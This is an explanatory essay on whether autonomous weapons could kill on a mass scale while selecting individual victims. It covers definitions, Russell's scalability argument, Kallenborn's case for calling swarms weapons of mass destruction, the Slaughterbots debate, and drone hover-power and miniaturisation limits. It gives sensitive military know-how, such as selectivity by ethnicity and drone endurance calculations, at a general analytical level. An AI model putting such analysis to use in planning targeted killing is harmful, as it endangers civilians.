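# Could autonomous weapons combine mass killing with precision?

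## What would a weapon that is both extremely lethal and precise be?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces already have several kinds, including naval guns that fire on incoming missiles and drones that hunt for radar stations. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes a heated debate about these weapons among scholars and politicians. According to the paper, most of the debate concerns the law and morality of letting a machine kill, and much less of it concerns how many people such machines could kill.

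A few researchers and campaigners argue that cheap autonomous weapons, launched by the hundred thousand, could kill on the scale of a nuclear bomb while singling out each victim. Some have asked whether such weapons could threaten the whole human population. There is no public evidence that anyone has built a weapon this lethal and precise. The best-known depiction is *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which very small drones hunt down individual people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, made the film.

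The hypothetical weapon that could combine mass killing with precision is a very large number of anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed to attack people. Other autonomous weapons attack crewed vehicles and military installations, or attack other autonomous weapons, as automated missile defences do. In the Future of Life Institute essay *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Anthony Aguirre is mainly concerned with anti-personnel weapons. He worries less about those that attack crewed vehicles and installations, because their targets are more likely to be military.

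### Lethality and three meanings of precision

Lethality is how many people a weapon, or a force armed with it, can kill. Writers on drones use "precision" for at least three properties. Accuracy is how close a weapon comes to the point or object it was aimed at. Discrimination, a term from the laws of war, means telling lawful targets from civilians and others the law protects, such as wounded soldiers. Selectivity means choosing victims by any attribute, such as a name, a uniform or an ethnicity, whether or not the law allows it.

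A weapon can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose an attacker loads a photograph of a militia commander into a drone, and the software matches it to the commander's brother, a schoolteacher. The drone flies through the right window and kills only the teacher. The strike had perfect accuracy, but it lacked discrimination, because the teacher was a civilian, and selectivity, because the attacker meant to kill the commander. Suppose another attacker sets out to kill every member of a religious minority in a town and makes no mistakes. That attack has the highest possible accuracy and selectivity but no discrimination.

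Campaigners most fear weapons that would target people by group. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* warns of weapons that select people by perceived age, gender, race, ethnicity or religious dress, and links them to ethnic cleansing and genocide. Aguirre's essay claims that autonomous weapons would "discriminate" among targets much better than other weapons of mass destruction. He uses the word for both lawfully sparing civilians and hunting an ethnic group. That standard is easy to beat, since a nuclear warhead does neither.

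The word "perceived" also matters, because a camera records how someone looks, which is an uncertain guide to who they are. In a large attack, even a small error rate leads to many deaths. Suppose an attacker wants to kill 1,000 particular people in a city of one million, and the recognition software finds all of them but also wrongly matches one in every hundred of the other residents. It would flag about 11,000 people, of whom only one in eleven was an intended victim. Although the software sounds 99 percent reliable, most of the people killed would be the wrong ones, however accurately each drone flew.

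### Where known weapons stand

We can classify familiar weapons using only two measures: how many people one attack kills, and how precisely the attacker can choose the victims. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Weapon | Deaths in one attack | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle | One to a few | High: the shooter can choose each victim |
| Guided missile | One to hundreds | Moderate: the attacker chooses a vehicle or building, along with everyone in it |
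| Area bombing raid | Up to about 100,000 in the worst case | Low: the attacker chooses a district |
| Nuclear warhead | Tens to hundreds of thousands on a city | Very low: the attacker chooses a city |
| Contagious pathogen | Possibly millions | Almost none once it spreads |

Weapons further down the table kill more people and give the attacker less choice over who dies. An explosion or fire kills whoever is within its reach, so an attacker who wants one bomb to kill more people must give up control over who they are. Maas and colleagues report that the atomic bombs of 1945 killed at least 140,000 people in Hiroshima and 74,000 in Nagasaki. Aguirre cites an estimate that a modern 100-kiloton warhead on downtown San Francisco would kill 200,000 people and injure 400,000. A pathogen kills by passing from person to person, and nobody steers it after its release. The influenza of 1918, a natural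 outbreak, killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population.

No known weapon stands in the remaining corner, where one attack kills a great many people and the attacker has chosen each of them.

People have carried out selective mass killing without such a weapon, though. In Rwanda in 1994, people armed largely with machetes and small arms murdered hundreds of thousands of Tutsi in about a hundred days, picking them out by ethnicity. They could do so because there were so many killers. Aguirre argues that deaths from guns, aircraft and tanks also grow roughly in line with the number of people who take part in causing them. He and others fear that autonomous weapons would be scalable, meaning that the number of people killed could grow without a matching growth in the number doing the killing.

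Writers have imagined other future weapons that could be both extremely lethal and precise, such as pathogens that would harm only people with certain genes and machines built at the scale of molecules. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, lists autonomous weapons with bioweapons and nanotechnology among the new weapons of mass destruction that AI systems might create. Autonomous weapons are the closest of these to existing technology. Small drones, cameras and recognition software are already on sale, and Aguirre calls their combination into a mass weapon "near-future technology". He describes molecular machines as the far end of the same trend towards miniaturisation.

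### What makes a weapon autonomous

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gives a widely cited definition of autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, movement, weight or a radio signal. If the readings fit a stored "target profile", for example the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. The weapon "selects" a target only in the sense that the readings match the profile. According to a later ICRC paper (2026), the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

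Nothing in this sequence requires artificial intelligence, and several old weapons fit it. Maas and colleagues treat the torpedoes that homed in on sound in the Second World War as forerunners. Dozens of countries protect their warships with close-in weapon systems, rapid-fire guns that track an approaching missile and shoot at it just before it would hit. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. A 2017 survey cited by Maas and colleagues counted 49 deployed weapon systems that could engage targets without an operator's involvement.

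Most existing autonomous weapons are very different from the hypothetical one. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them.

The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. An anti-personnel mine attacks people, but its target profile is a weight on the ground, so a soldier or a child can set it off. Autonomy alone therefore does not make a weapon selective. Selectivity depends on how much the sensors can detect about a person and how well the stored profile describes the people the attacker intends to target.

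News reports often mislabel three other technologies as autonomous weapons. The first is remote control. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, with a machine gun whose operator was more than 1,000 miles away. Maas and colleagues write that software reportedly corrected for a delay of over a second and a half between the operator's commands and the gun's response, so that he could hit a moving target. The gun was not autonomous, because a human chose the victim and fired.

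In terminal guidance, software steers a drone over the last stretch to its target, which is useful if the radio link fails. A person has usually picked the target beforehand, and the ICRC excludes such "locking on" from its definition. It also excludes decision-support software, which analyses data and may recommend targets to a commander. This software can greatly speed up killing, but it does not apply force itself.

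A drone under terminal guidance can look the same to an observer as one that found its own target, which makes it harder to describe current wars accurately. Anews, a Turkish news site, noted in November 2026 that public information does not always show how far a human was involved in a given attack.

Military writers also classify weapons by the role of the human operator. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, lists the usual three categories. With a human "in the loop", the weapon does nothing until a person acts, as with an ordinary pistol. With a human "on the loop", the weapon does part of the work alone, and a person can always step in. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets by itself once activated.

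The boundaries between these grades are blurry. *Warfare* classes sentry guns, the US Navy's Phalanx close-in gun and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence as out of the loop, because people monitor and react so much more slowly than the machine. Yet a commander can switch off a sentry gun, even one that may fire at anything that moves within its zone, which sounds like being on the loop. The ICRC describes close-in guns as human-supervised, with a user who can cancel an attack. Both descriptions can be true of the same gun, because they give different weight to a veto that a person may have only seconds to use.

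Diplomats use much the same wording as the ICRC. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. In an unofficial transcript of the September 2026 UN talks, the chair explains that a system's capability is what counts, whatever its designers' purpose.

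### Drones, swarms and weapons of mass destruction

A drone is a vehicle, usually an aircraft, with no crew on board. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a pilot on the ground makes every decision. Some autonomous weapons, such as landmines, are not drones.

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. In one American experiment, military jets released 103 small Perdix drones, which made decisions collectively, adapted their formation and showed "self-healing" behaviour, a phrase that Maas and colleagues repeat. A thousand drones that take off together and fly to a thousand separate addresses are not a swarm, although newspapers often call them one. The hypothetical weapon might not need to be a swarm, because an attack on many individuals might need very little coordination. A swarm also doesn't have to choose its own targets, since its drones can keep formation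 by themselves while a person decides what they attack.

"Weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) is a contested legal and political category that usually covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Aguirre proposes to define it instead by whether one person using the weapon can directly cause many deaths with little supporting organisation, and he concludes that some anti-personnel autonomous weapons would "easily qualify". That conclusion follows from his definition, which is essentially scalability, and does not establish how many people such weapons could kill. Maas and colleagues describe the WMD label as part of an effort by disarmament campaigners to stigmatise these weapons.

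### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

Any claim that a weapon threatens the world needs a threshold for what counts as a global catastrophe. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) suggests that an event that killed 10,000 people might not qualify, but one that killed 10 million or caused $10 trillion in economic damage would, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed. Baum's *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009) uses the upper figures as its definition.

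Maas and colleagues wanted a single threshold for global catastrophe because attacks with military AI might fall within the range of 10,000 to 10 million deaths. They chose at least one million deaths, caused by one event or a series of directly connected events, within minutes to several years and across at least several regions of the world. Because of the geographical condition, an attack that killed a million people in one country would not count as a global catastrophe, even though it would be among the worst massacres in history.

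A weapon that killed a million people would kill about one in 8,000 of the some eight billion alive, which is far short of extinction. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, across all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or have children. The term "existential" risk is slightly broader and also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin argued that autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk if several conditions held, including extremely cheap drones and lagging defences. According to Maas and colleagues, he thought that even then drone swarms were unlikely to become an existential risk, but that they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a global war.

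## Why might autonomy make precise killing possible on a mass scale?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known argument that autonomous weapons could kill very large numbers of people. Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, a short article for the World Economic Forum, argued that such weapons matter mainly because they are scalable, and less because they would outfight soldiers. He explained in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), that he took the idea from computing. A computer service is scalable if it can do a thousand times as much work with a thousand times as much hardware. Google, for example, answers billions of searches a day by running many computers, without needing a person to handle each one.

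Russell argues that with ordinary weapons, the number of people an attacker can kill depends on how many people the attacker can arm, because somebody has to carry and fire each weapon. Nobody has to fire an autonomous weapon. People must still acquire, program and launch the weapons, but Russell thinks only a few would be needed, however large the attack. If he is right, a few people could kill a very large number.

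His example is the Kalashnikov rifle. A million Kalashnikovs can kill many people, but only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need something close to a whole state to support them. A million autonomous weapons would need "just a few people", with no pilots, support staff or medical corps. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons*, a Future of Life Institute campaign page, likewise argues that an army that buys twice as many guns must also recruit twice as many soldiers, whereas one person could activate a swarm of any size.

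Russell compares this with nuclear weapons, which designers scaled up from kilotons to megatons. A bigger bomb kills more people by reaching further, so it also kills more bystanders, whereas a bigger fleet of autonomous weapons kills more people by repeating a small attack many times. Each weapon uses its own sensors to look for a matching target, so the millionth attack could in principle be as selective as the first.

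Autonomy makes killing scalable only if the weapon can also move and find people. Landmines are therefore a counterexample to Russell's claim in the podcast that scalability is "a logical consequence of autonomy". They are autonomous, a few people can lay a great many of them, and nobody has to fire them. But a mine kills only people who come near it, so doubling the number of mines in an empty field kills nobody. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies, therefore reserves the term "fully autonomous" for weapons that both move by themselves and choose their own targets.

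### How many killers has mass killing needed?

The Rwandan genocide supports Russell's historical claim about ordinary weapons. Peter Lee, who teaches politics and ethics at the University of Portsmouth, compared the genocide with *Slaughterbots* in a 2017 essay, republished by Portside, and put the dead at 850,000. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated in 2004 that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the violence. On these figures, each participant killed four or five people on average, and a lower estimate of the death toll would reduce that average. At that rate, killing a million people would take more than 200,000 people willing to kill.

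Bombing fits the claim less well. On the night of 9 March 1945, about 280 American B-29 bombers set fire to a large part of Tokyo. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 84,000 people died, and other estimates are higher. By the Survey's count, the roughly 3,000 airmen, eleven to a plane, killed nearly 30 people each, several times the rate in Rwanda. Five months later, a single bomber with twelve men aboard dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, which killed about 90,000 to 146,000 people, according to Kallenborn's study.

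Aguirre includes aircraft among the weapons whose death toll grows roughly in line with the number of people involved. The bombing of Tokyo fits this pattern, because twice as many bombers would have needed twice as many airmen. But it also shows that the number of deaths per person involved matters more than whether the two grow in proportion. If one supervisor could oversee a thousand drones, deaths would still be proportional to the number of supervisors, but each supervisor could kill up to a thousand people. An attacker could therefore make killing far easier than it has been without removing every human operator.

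The rate also depends on who counts as a participant. Mechanics, planners, sailors and factory workers supported the airmen who bombed Tokyo. The project that built the atomic bomb employed more than 100,000 people. If everyone who contributed counts, the gap between Rwanda and Hiroshima is far smaller.

Each airman could kill so many people because he did not have to select individual victims. In Rwanda, by contrast, the killers checked identity cards at roadblocks and hunted down neighbours they knew by name. History therefore supports a narrower version of Russell's claim: mass killing has needed a great many people, except in some cases where it was indiscriminate.

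Nazi extermination camps are a hard case even for the narrower version. At Treblinka, a few dozen German staff and about a hundred guards murdered around 900,000 people, nearly all Jews. But far larger numbers of police, officials and railway workers had already identified the victims, forced them from their homes and transported them to the camp. Most of the labour went into finding and holding people. An autonomous weapon might save much of that labour if it could search for its victims as well as kill them, but it would save little if it could only kill.

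Personal data would make such a search easier. Aguirre suggests that an attacker could collect identities from the internet and match them by facial recognition. Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, a 2019 article based on interviews with Russell and others, cites the Chinese government's theft of records on some 22 million American federal employees, contractors and relatives. An attacker with such a list would know where to look, although people move, travel and lend their houses to friends.

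### The people behind the drones

Whether a few people could launch a mass attack depends on how much work remains once drones no longer need pilots. Pilots are a bottleneck. In the podcast, Kallenborn contrasts a drone operator with a security guard, who can watch 50 video feeds because almost nothing happens in 50 empty hallways. The drone operator is watching a battle, where everything moves and some of the people on screen are trying to hide. His study cites 2017 RAND Corporation research in which about a third of the US Air Force drone operators in a focus group showed signs of burnout. He concludes that one operator per drone would be infeasible for a force of tens or hundreds of thousands of attack drones.

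An attack with autonomous drones would still require other human work. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones into Russia by truck and used them to attack air bases. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own pilot, and took more than a year and a half to prepare. Full autonomy would have removed the need for the pilots, but not for the agents, the drivers or the long preparation.

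Distance makes much of this work hard to avoid. A reader on an online forum objected to the section of Aguirre's essay headed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, arguing that small drones cannot fly far, so an attack from one or a few shipping containers would threaten only a limited area. Kallenborn also calls onboard power the main limit on how long a swarm can operate. Larger "motherships" or charging stations could extend that time, but they would be obvious targets, and rain, snow or wind could still force the drones down. Aguirre's essay had already argued that enough drones to kill 100,000 people could plausibly fit in one container and that an attacker could easily deploy them remotely. That might hold for one city, but an attack on 50 cities needs at least 50 launch sites, and somebody has to prepare each of them without being caught.

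The evidence that drones are easy to scale is also weaker than it looks. Kallenborn, in an article for the Modern War Institute, notes that the chipmaker Intel flew 100 drones together in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. These were light shows in which the drones flew a planned display, did not have to find anything and faced no enemy fire. The flights demonstrate that software can keep a large formation in order, but that may not be the hardest part of attacking scattered people.

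The main constraint is manufacturing. Russell told Breaking Defense that colleagues who work on drones could build a weapon to find and kill an individual "as a class project", but that mass production is the obstacle to a mass attack. His "few people" would therefore need a factory, or a supplier with one, to carry out such an attack without an army.

Even so, his claim holds in one sense. Many people may contribute to an attack, but far fewer have to agree to it. Workers who assemble drones for a defence ministry may believe that the drones will only ever attack enemy soldiers. A massacre with rifles needs a willing person behind each weapon at the moment of killing, whereas one with stockpiled autonomous weapons needs only the consent of those who program and launch them. That could be a very small group if a government already owns the stockpile. Terrorists without a supplier would still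 have to make the weapons themselves.

### Aguirre's definition and the power of one person

Under Aguirre's definition, a weapon is a WMD if one person can use it to directly cause many deaths, without needing the consent of others to carry out the killing. Dictators and generals have ordered mass killings throughout history, but thousands of other people had to carry out the orders. Some of those people refused or deserted, and others took bribes or warned the victims. Russell remarks that autonomous weapons would be well suited to repression because they cannot be bribed or swayed by pleas for mercy.

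The same reasoning applies to a lone killer. Aguirre lists four things that usually stop one person from killing another: the difficulty of doing it, the fear of being caught, the physical danger and an innate moral aversion. A programmable weapon would weaken or remove all of them. Designers could make the weapon refuse illegal orders, but Aguirre doubts that they would, because a weapon able to disobey its user creates other dangers.

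Aguirre's definition captures something that lists of weapon types miss, but it has two gaps. It gives no number for "many" deaths. It also has to exclude the work of making the weapon, because nuclear weapons, which he says cost billions of dollars to develop, would otherwise not qualify. The definition therefore covers who can use a finished weapon, but not how likely anyone is to produce one. Aguirre bases his argument that production would be cheap on a separate estimate of the cost per death.

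### Kallenborn's case for treating swarms as WMD

Kallenborn, an American consultant who specialises in drone swarms and WMD, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He argues that armed, fully autonomous drone swarms count as WMD, while swarms under meaningful human control do not. Official definitions of WMD conflict, so he doesn't rely on one. The American researcher Seth Carus found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone.

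The United Nations adopted a definition of weapons of mass destruction in 1946. It covers atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" (Kallenborn, 2020, *In Defense of 'WMD'*). Kallenborn argues that this comparison sets almost no minimum level of destruction. Assassins have used the toxin ricin to kill a single man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov, and a handgun can also kill one person. Definitions based only on the number of deaths are also flawed, because they would include the airliners that terrorists crashed on 11 September 2001.

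He therefore asks why governments treat WMD differently from other weapons, and he finds three reasons. They can kill very many people. They raise a special moral objection, because their users cannot reliably spare civilians. They also injure people in unusual ways, through disease, poisoning or radiation. In his view, fully autonomous swarms match WMD in the scale of harm and the moral objection, but not in how they injure people, because they would carry ordinary bullets and explosives.

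Kallenborn argues that a swarm could pass any threshold of harm, because its owner could always add more drones. His rough benchmark is 1,000 drones, each with as much explosive as a hand grenade, though he says the threshold needs proper modelling. But enough rifles or ordinary bombs would also pass any threshold. Swarms differ from these only if operating them takes far fewer people, so Kallenborn's argument about harm depends on Russell's.

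In his study, he says that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD, and he ranks them alongside chemical weapons, some biological weapons and perhaps the smallest nuclear ones. Because swarms injure by conventional means, conventional defences can work against them, and he cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems already on the market. For the same reason, he expects swarms to deter an enemy less reliably than nuclear weapons would. He thinks swarms would be most effective against infantry in the open and crowds of civilians.

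Critics of the term "WMD" say it lumps together very different weapons and that politicians can exploit it, as they did before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Including swarms armed with explosives would make the category even more mixed. Kallenborn answers that the label has practical value. Two treaties forbid countries to place WMD on the seabed or in outer space, though neither defines the term, and the world's major powers have accepted limits on these weapons that they rejected for landmines.

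He also cites a 2012 Washington Post poll in which only 17 percent of Americans favoured military involvement in Syria, but 63 percent would favour it if the Syrian government used chemical weapons against its people. He takes this as evidence that the public reacts to chemical weapons themselves and does not confuse them with nuclear ones. The poll cannot show how people would react to a massacre by drones, which would injure their victims much as bullets and grenades do.

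### Could such weapons be both selective and indiscriminate?

Kallenborn calls fully autonomous swarms "inherently indiscriminate". That seems to contradict Aguirre's claim that autonomous weapons would discriminate much better than other WMD, an advantage he expects to grow.

Most of the conflict arises because the writers mean different kinds of precision. Kallenborn means discrimination in the legal sense, which requires a weapon to distinguish a soldier with a rifle from a farmer with a rake, perhaps through smoke or rain. The weapon must also understand the situation, because the farmer may own a rifle, a guerrilla may wear no uniform, and a soldier too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target, unless he is still aiming a gun. Kallenborn thought in 2020 that reliable judgements of this kind might take near-human intelligence.

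Aguirre mostly describes selectivity, imagining weapons that pick out people by uniform, clothing, language, ethnic group or individual identity. Some of these attributes are visible, and a weapon could search for them without understanding the situation. Kallenborn also warns that genocidal states might be drawn to swarms because ethnic markers are often physical and "therefore highly visible". A weapon could thus be selective enough for an attempt at genocide but unable to comply with the laws of war.

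The two writers also judge autonomous weapons by different standards. Aguirre compares them with nuclear warheads, while Kallenborn compares them with what the law requires of an attacker. A weapon that wrongly killed one civilian for every soldier could meet Aguirre's standard and still fall far short of Kallenborn's. Accurate navigation is not enough to meet the legal standard, since a drone can fly exactly where it was directed and hit the wrong person.

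Aguirre and Kallenborn still disagree about how easily such weapons could spare the wounded. Aguirre says they could "relatively easily" be set never to target children or the wounded, while Kallenborn counts recognising a wounded soldier among the hard cases. A cautious setting might avoid some mistakes, for example by sparing anyone who lies still, but unwounded soldiers would soon learn to lie still too. Aguirre gives reason to side with Kallenborn when he writes, elsewhere in the same essay, that the gap between what is effective and what is lawful may be wider for weapons than for any other use of AI.

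How long the gap will last is uncertain. Kallenborn's study quotes the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who predicted in 2012 that machines might manage limited discrimination in narrow circumstances within 50 years. Kallenborn also describes the view of another roboticist, Ronald Arkin, that robots could eventually do better than soldiers, partly because they feel no fear or anger and can risk holding their fire. Kallenborn objects that several of these advantages assume near-human judgement. He wrote that before most of the recent progress in AI, so his pessimism about the near future needs fresh evidence. He also expects the moral objection to weaken if the technology improves, which is hard to reconcile with the word "inherently".

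Errors could also spread through a swarm. Kallenborn points out that the drones share information, so if one mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, it can pass the mistake to all the others. Drones that take off together but do not communicate would avoid this failure.

If autonomous weapons could tell soldiers from civilians, Kallenborn would lose his moral reason for calling them WMD, but Aguirre's and Russell's worries would grow, because an attacker could use the same ability to find chosen civilians. In a related argument in 2016, Russell said that Arkin's hope that robots will save civilian lives assumes armies will use them only where they would have sent soldiers. He likened this to expecting cruise missiles to fly only where people once threw spears. Some owners would also lower a weapon's "humanitarian setting" below 100 percent.

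### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

The film *Slaughterbots* brought the scalability argument to a wide audience. Russell and the Future of Life Institute released it in November 2017, to coincide with UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Russell said he wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". In the film, an executive claims that $25 million worth of drones can kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians from one party and against student activists. According to Kallenborn, the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018.

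Some viewers found the film plausible. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, wrote in Lawfare that month that by simple estimates such weapons would not be difficult to mass-produce, and he feared they were inevitable. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, disagreed. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), written for the magazine IEEE Spectrum and his think tank CNAS, he called the film effective propaganda but a failed argument for a ban.

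Scharre accepted that the technology existed. He objected to four assumptions about how people would respond to it, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones and use them as WMD.
- There will be no effective defence against them.
- Governments will be unable to keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists will be able to carry out large, coordinated attacks.

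He judged these to range from questionable to "completely fanciful". He argued that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that something as simple as chicken wire could stop the drones in the film. He thought terrorists would get hold of crude autonomous weapons, because the parts and software were already too widespread to control. But he regarded a few homemade drones as a very different threat from a military arsenal, and he doubted that a treaty could prevent them.

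Russell, Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all of whom had worked with the Future of Life Institute, replied in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, also in IEEE Spectrum. The blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces their central argument that weapons that need no individual supervision are potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction, because a small number of people can launch as many as they like. They answered Scharre's doubts about mass production by citing the Switchblade, an already mass-produced American anti-personnel drone with a 0.6-metre wingspan. They also argued that earlier arms treaties contradicted his claim that a ban would be ineffective.

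The Switchblade showed that a government would buy small drones designed to kill people, but it was much larger than the drones in the film, and a person chose its targets. The war in Ukraine has since strengthened the point about manufacturing, because Russia and Ukraine have each produced small attack drones by the million. Human pilots steer most of these drones. Neither country has built them to kill a whole population, so Scharre's doubt about governments' intentions still stands.

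Scharre replied in February 2018 with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He wrote that the two sides largely agreed about what the technology could do but disagreed about what would happen in the real world. He and Russell still disagreed about this when they spoke to Breaking Defense in 2019. Scharre said that people were already working on countermeasures and would invest more as the threat grew. Russell said that legal mass production could make lethal swarms as easy to obtain as assault rifles, and he called for a treaty with inspections to detect secret factories.

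Scharre also doubted that a ban would cover the film's drones, which he called "fairly discriminate". The drones are selective, since they kill the people their users have chosen, but they are not discriminate in the legal sense, because those people are politicians and students, whom the law protects.

Two of the four assumptions concern terrorists, and the scalability argument does not depend on them. If the attacker is a government, no weapons have to leak, and it can use its own factories, soldiers and launch sites. Scharre could therefore be right about terrorists without ruling out a mass attack by a state. Ruling that out would depend on his other two objections, that governments would not build such an arsenal and that defenders could stop it.

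## What technical limits would decide whether such a weapon is possible?

Scharre and Russell agreed in 2018 that the technology for small autonomous weapons largely existed, but it was spread across separate machines. A camera drone could fly for twenty minutes, a data centre could match one face against millions, and a robot lighter than a paperclip could hover while attached to a power cable. The drones in *Slaughterbots* combine these abilities in a palm-sized body, and the scalability argument depends on many thousands of copies working without supervision. The physics of flight makes the smallest versions very hard to build, and the weaknesses of recognition software would make a version of any size less selective than its owner intended.

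### The power a drone needs to hover

A drone with rotors stays up by pushing air downwards. It uses power the whole time it is in the air, even when it is going nowhere. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2021), in *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters*, calculate the power from the momentum of the moving air. With the losses in the motors added, their formula becomes:

P = (mg)^(3/2) / (η√(2ρA))

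P is the electrical power in watts, m is the drone's mass in kilograms, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The rotors must hold up the drone's weight, mg. ρ is the density of the air, about 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre at sea level, and A is the total area that the rotors sweep, in square metres. The efficiency, η, is the fraction of the electrical power that does useful work on the air. Big rotors save power because they move a lot of air slowly. If a drone doubles in weight and keeps the same rotors, it needs 2.8 times the power.

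The Mini 5 Pro, a civilian camera drone, weighs 249.9 grams according to its Chinese maker, DJI, which gives a weight of 2.45 newtons. DJI lists its propellers as six inches across, so the four of them sweep 0.073 square metres. For larger drones, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza assume that the rotors are 60 percent efficient and the motors 75 percent, which makes η equal to 0.45. The power is then:

P = 2.45^(3/2) / (0.45 × √(2 × 1.225 × 0.073)) ≈ 20 watts

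The battery holds 19.52 watt-hours, so it should last 19.52 / 20 hours, or about 58 minutes.

DJI advertises only 36 minutes, which it measured by flying the drone slowly forward in a wind tunnel until the battery ran out. The real drone therefore draws about 32 watts. The formula understates how much power small rotors waste, and the camera, sensors and radio also use some. DJI puts the typical flight at 21 minutes in a breeze, with enough charge kept back to fly home. DJI's bigger battery for the same drone stores 72 percent more energy but extends the longest flight by only 44 percent, because the drone has to carry the extra weight.

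### Why very small drones have short flights

By this formula, smaller drones seem to need less power for their weight. Halving every dimension of a drone cuts its mass to an eighth, its rotor area to a quarter and its ideal power to about an eleventh, so each kilogram needs roughly 30 percent less power. Commercial drones partly fit this pattern. In Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza's comparison, a 15.5-kilogram DJI drone flies for 18 minutes and a 0.9-kilogram one for 46, although the heavier drone also has less battery energy for its weight.

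Below a few hundred grams the trend reverses. According to *Energy efficient perching and takeoff of a miniature rotorcraft*, flight times drop to a couple of minutes for vehicles under 100 grams. One reason is that air behaves like a thicker fluid at small scales, so friction takes a larger share of the power. Typical rotors are 50 to 70 percent efficient, but small ones often fall below 50 percent. In one set of hover tests, reported in *Wing-Rotor Aerodynamic Interactions in Small UAVs During Hover and Cruise* (2026), the highest efficiency was 42.8 percent.

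Electric motors also become less efficient as they shrink, according to *Development of a solar powered multirotor micro aerial vehicle*. In simulations from *Adaptive control strategies for button motor actuated insect scale flapping wing MAV*, one type of tiny motor reached 52 percent efficiency and another 36 percent, even with some energy recovered from the beating wings. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza measured about 75 percent for normal drone motors.

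The weight of the parts is another limit. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) reports an attempt to scale down an earlier design, in which the wing motors, control board and battery did not shrink in proportion to the wings. The paper calls this a "component-level scaling floor". As a machine gets smaller, its electronics take up a growing share of its mass and leave less for the battery.

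These losses can greatly increase the power a small aircraft needs. *Analysis and Testing of a Flyable Micro Flapping-Wing Rotor* describes a 27.8-gram flyer with flapping rotors that needs 13.9 watts to take off. That is about 500 watts per kilogram, nearly four times what the Mini 5 Pro uses, and it would drain the flyer's battery in under two and a half minutes. A conventional quadcopter of the same weight might need less power.

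Better batteries would relax this limit, but lithium batteries have improved by only a few percent a year. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin put more hope in miniature fuel engines, citing a claim that they could be 700 times more energy-efficient than batteries. That is hard to believe, because petrol holds only about 45 times as much energy per kilogram as the Mini 5 Pro's battery, and tiny engines waste most of it. Engineers can also save energy by avoiding free flight. The small drone in *Hoverflie* (2026) rides on a cushion of air just above the ground, which extends its endurance by about 60 percent, but the shrouds that make this possible cut its endurance in ordinary flight by 30 percent.

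### Flying robots the size of insects

Research on insect-sized robots advanced quickly in 2025 and 2026, mostly in control and durability. In January 2025, a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported a robot lighter than a paperclip that stayed in the air for 17 minutes, about 100 times longer than its predecessors, according to ScienceBlog's *Robot bug could help pollinate crops*. Kevin Chen, who led the work, said this was probably more flying time than the whole field had accumulated before. The robot's mechanism was durable, but its power and control came from outside. MIT News' *MIT engineers design an aerial microrobot* describes a later robot from the same laboratory that could fly as fast as a bumblebee.

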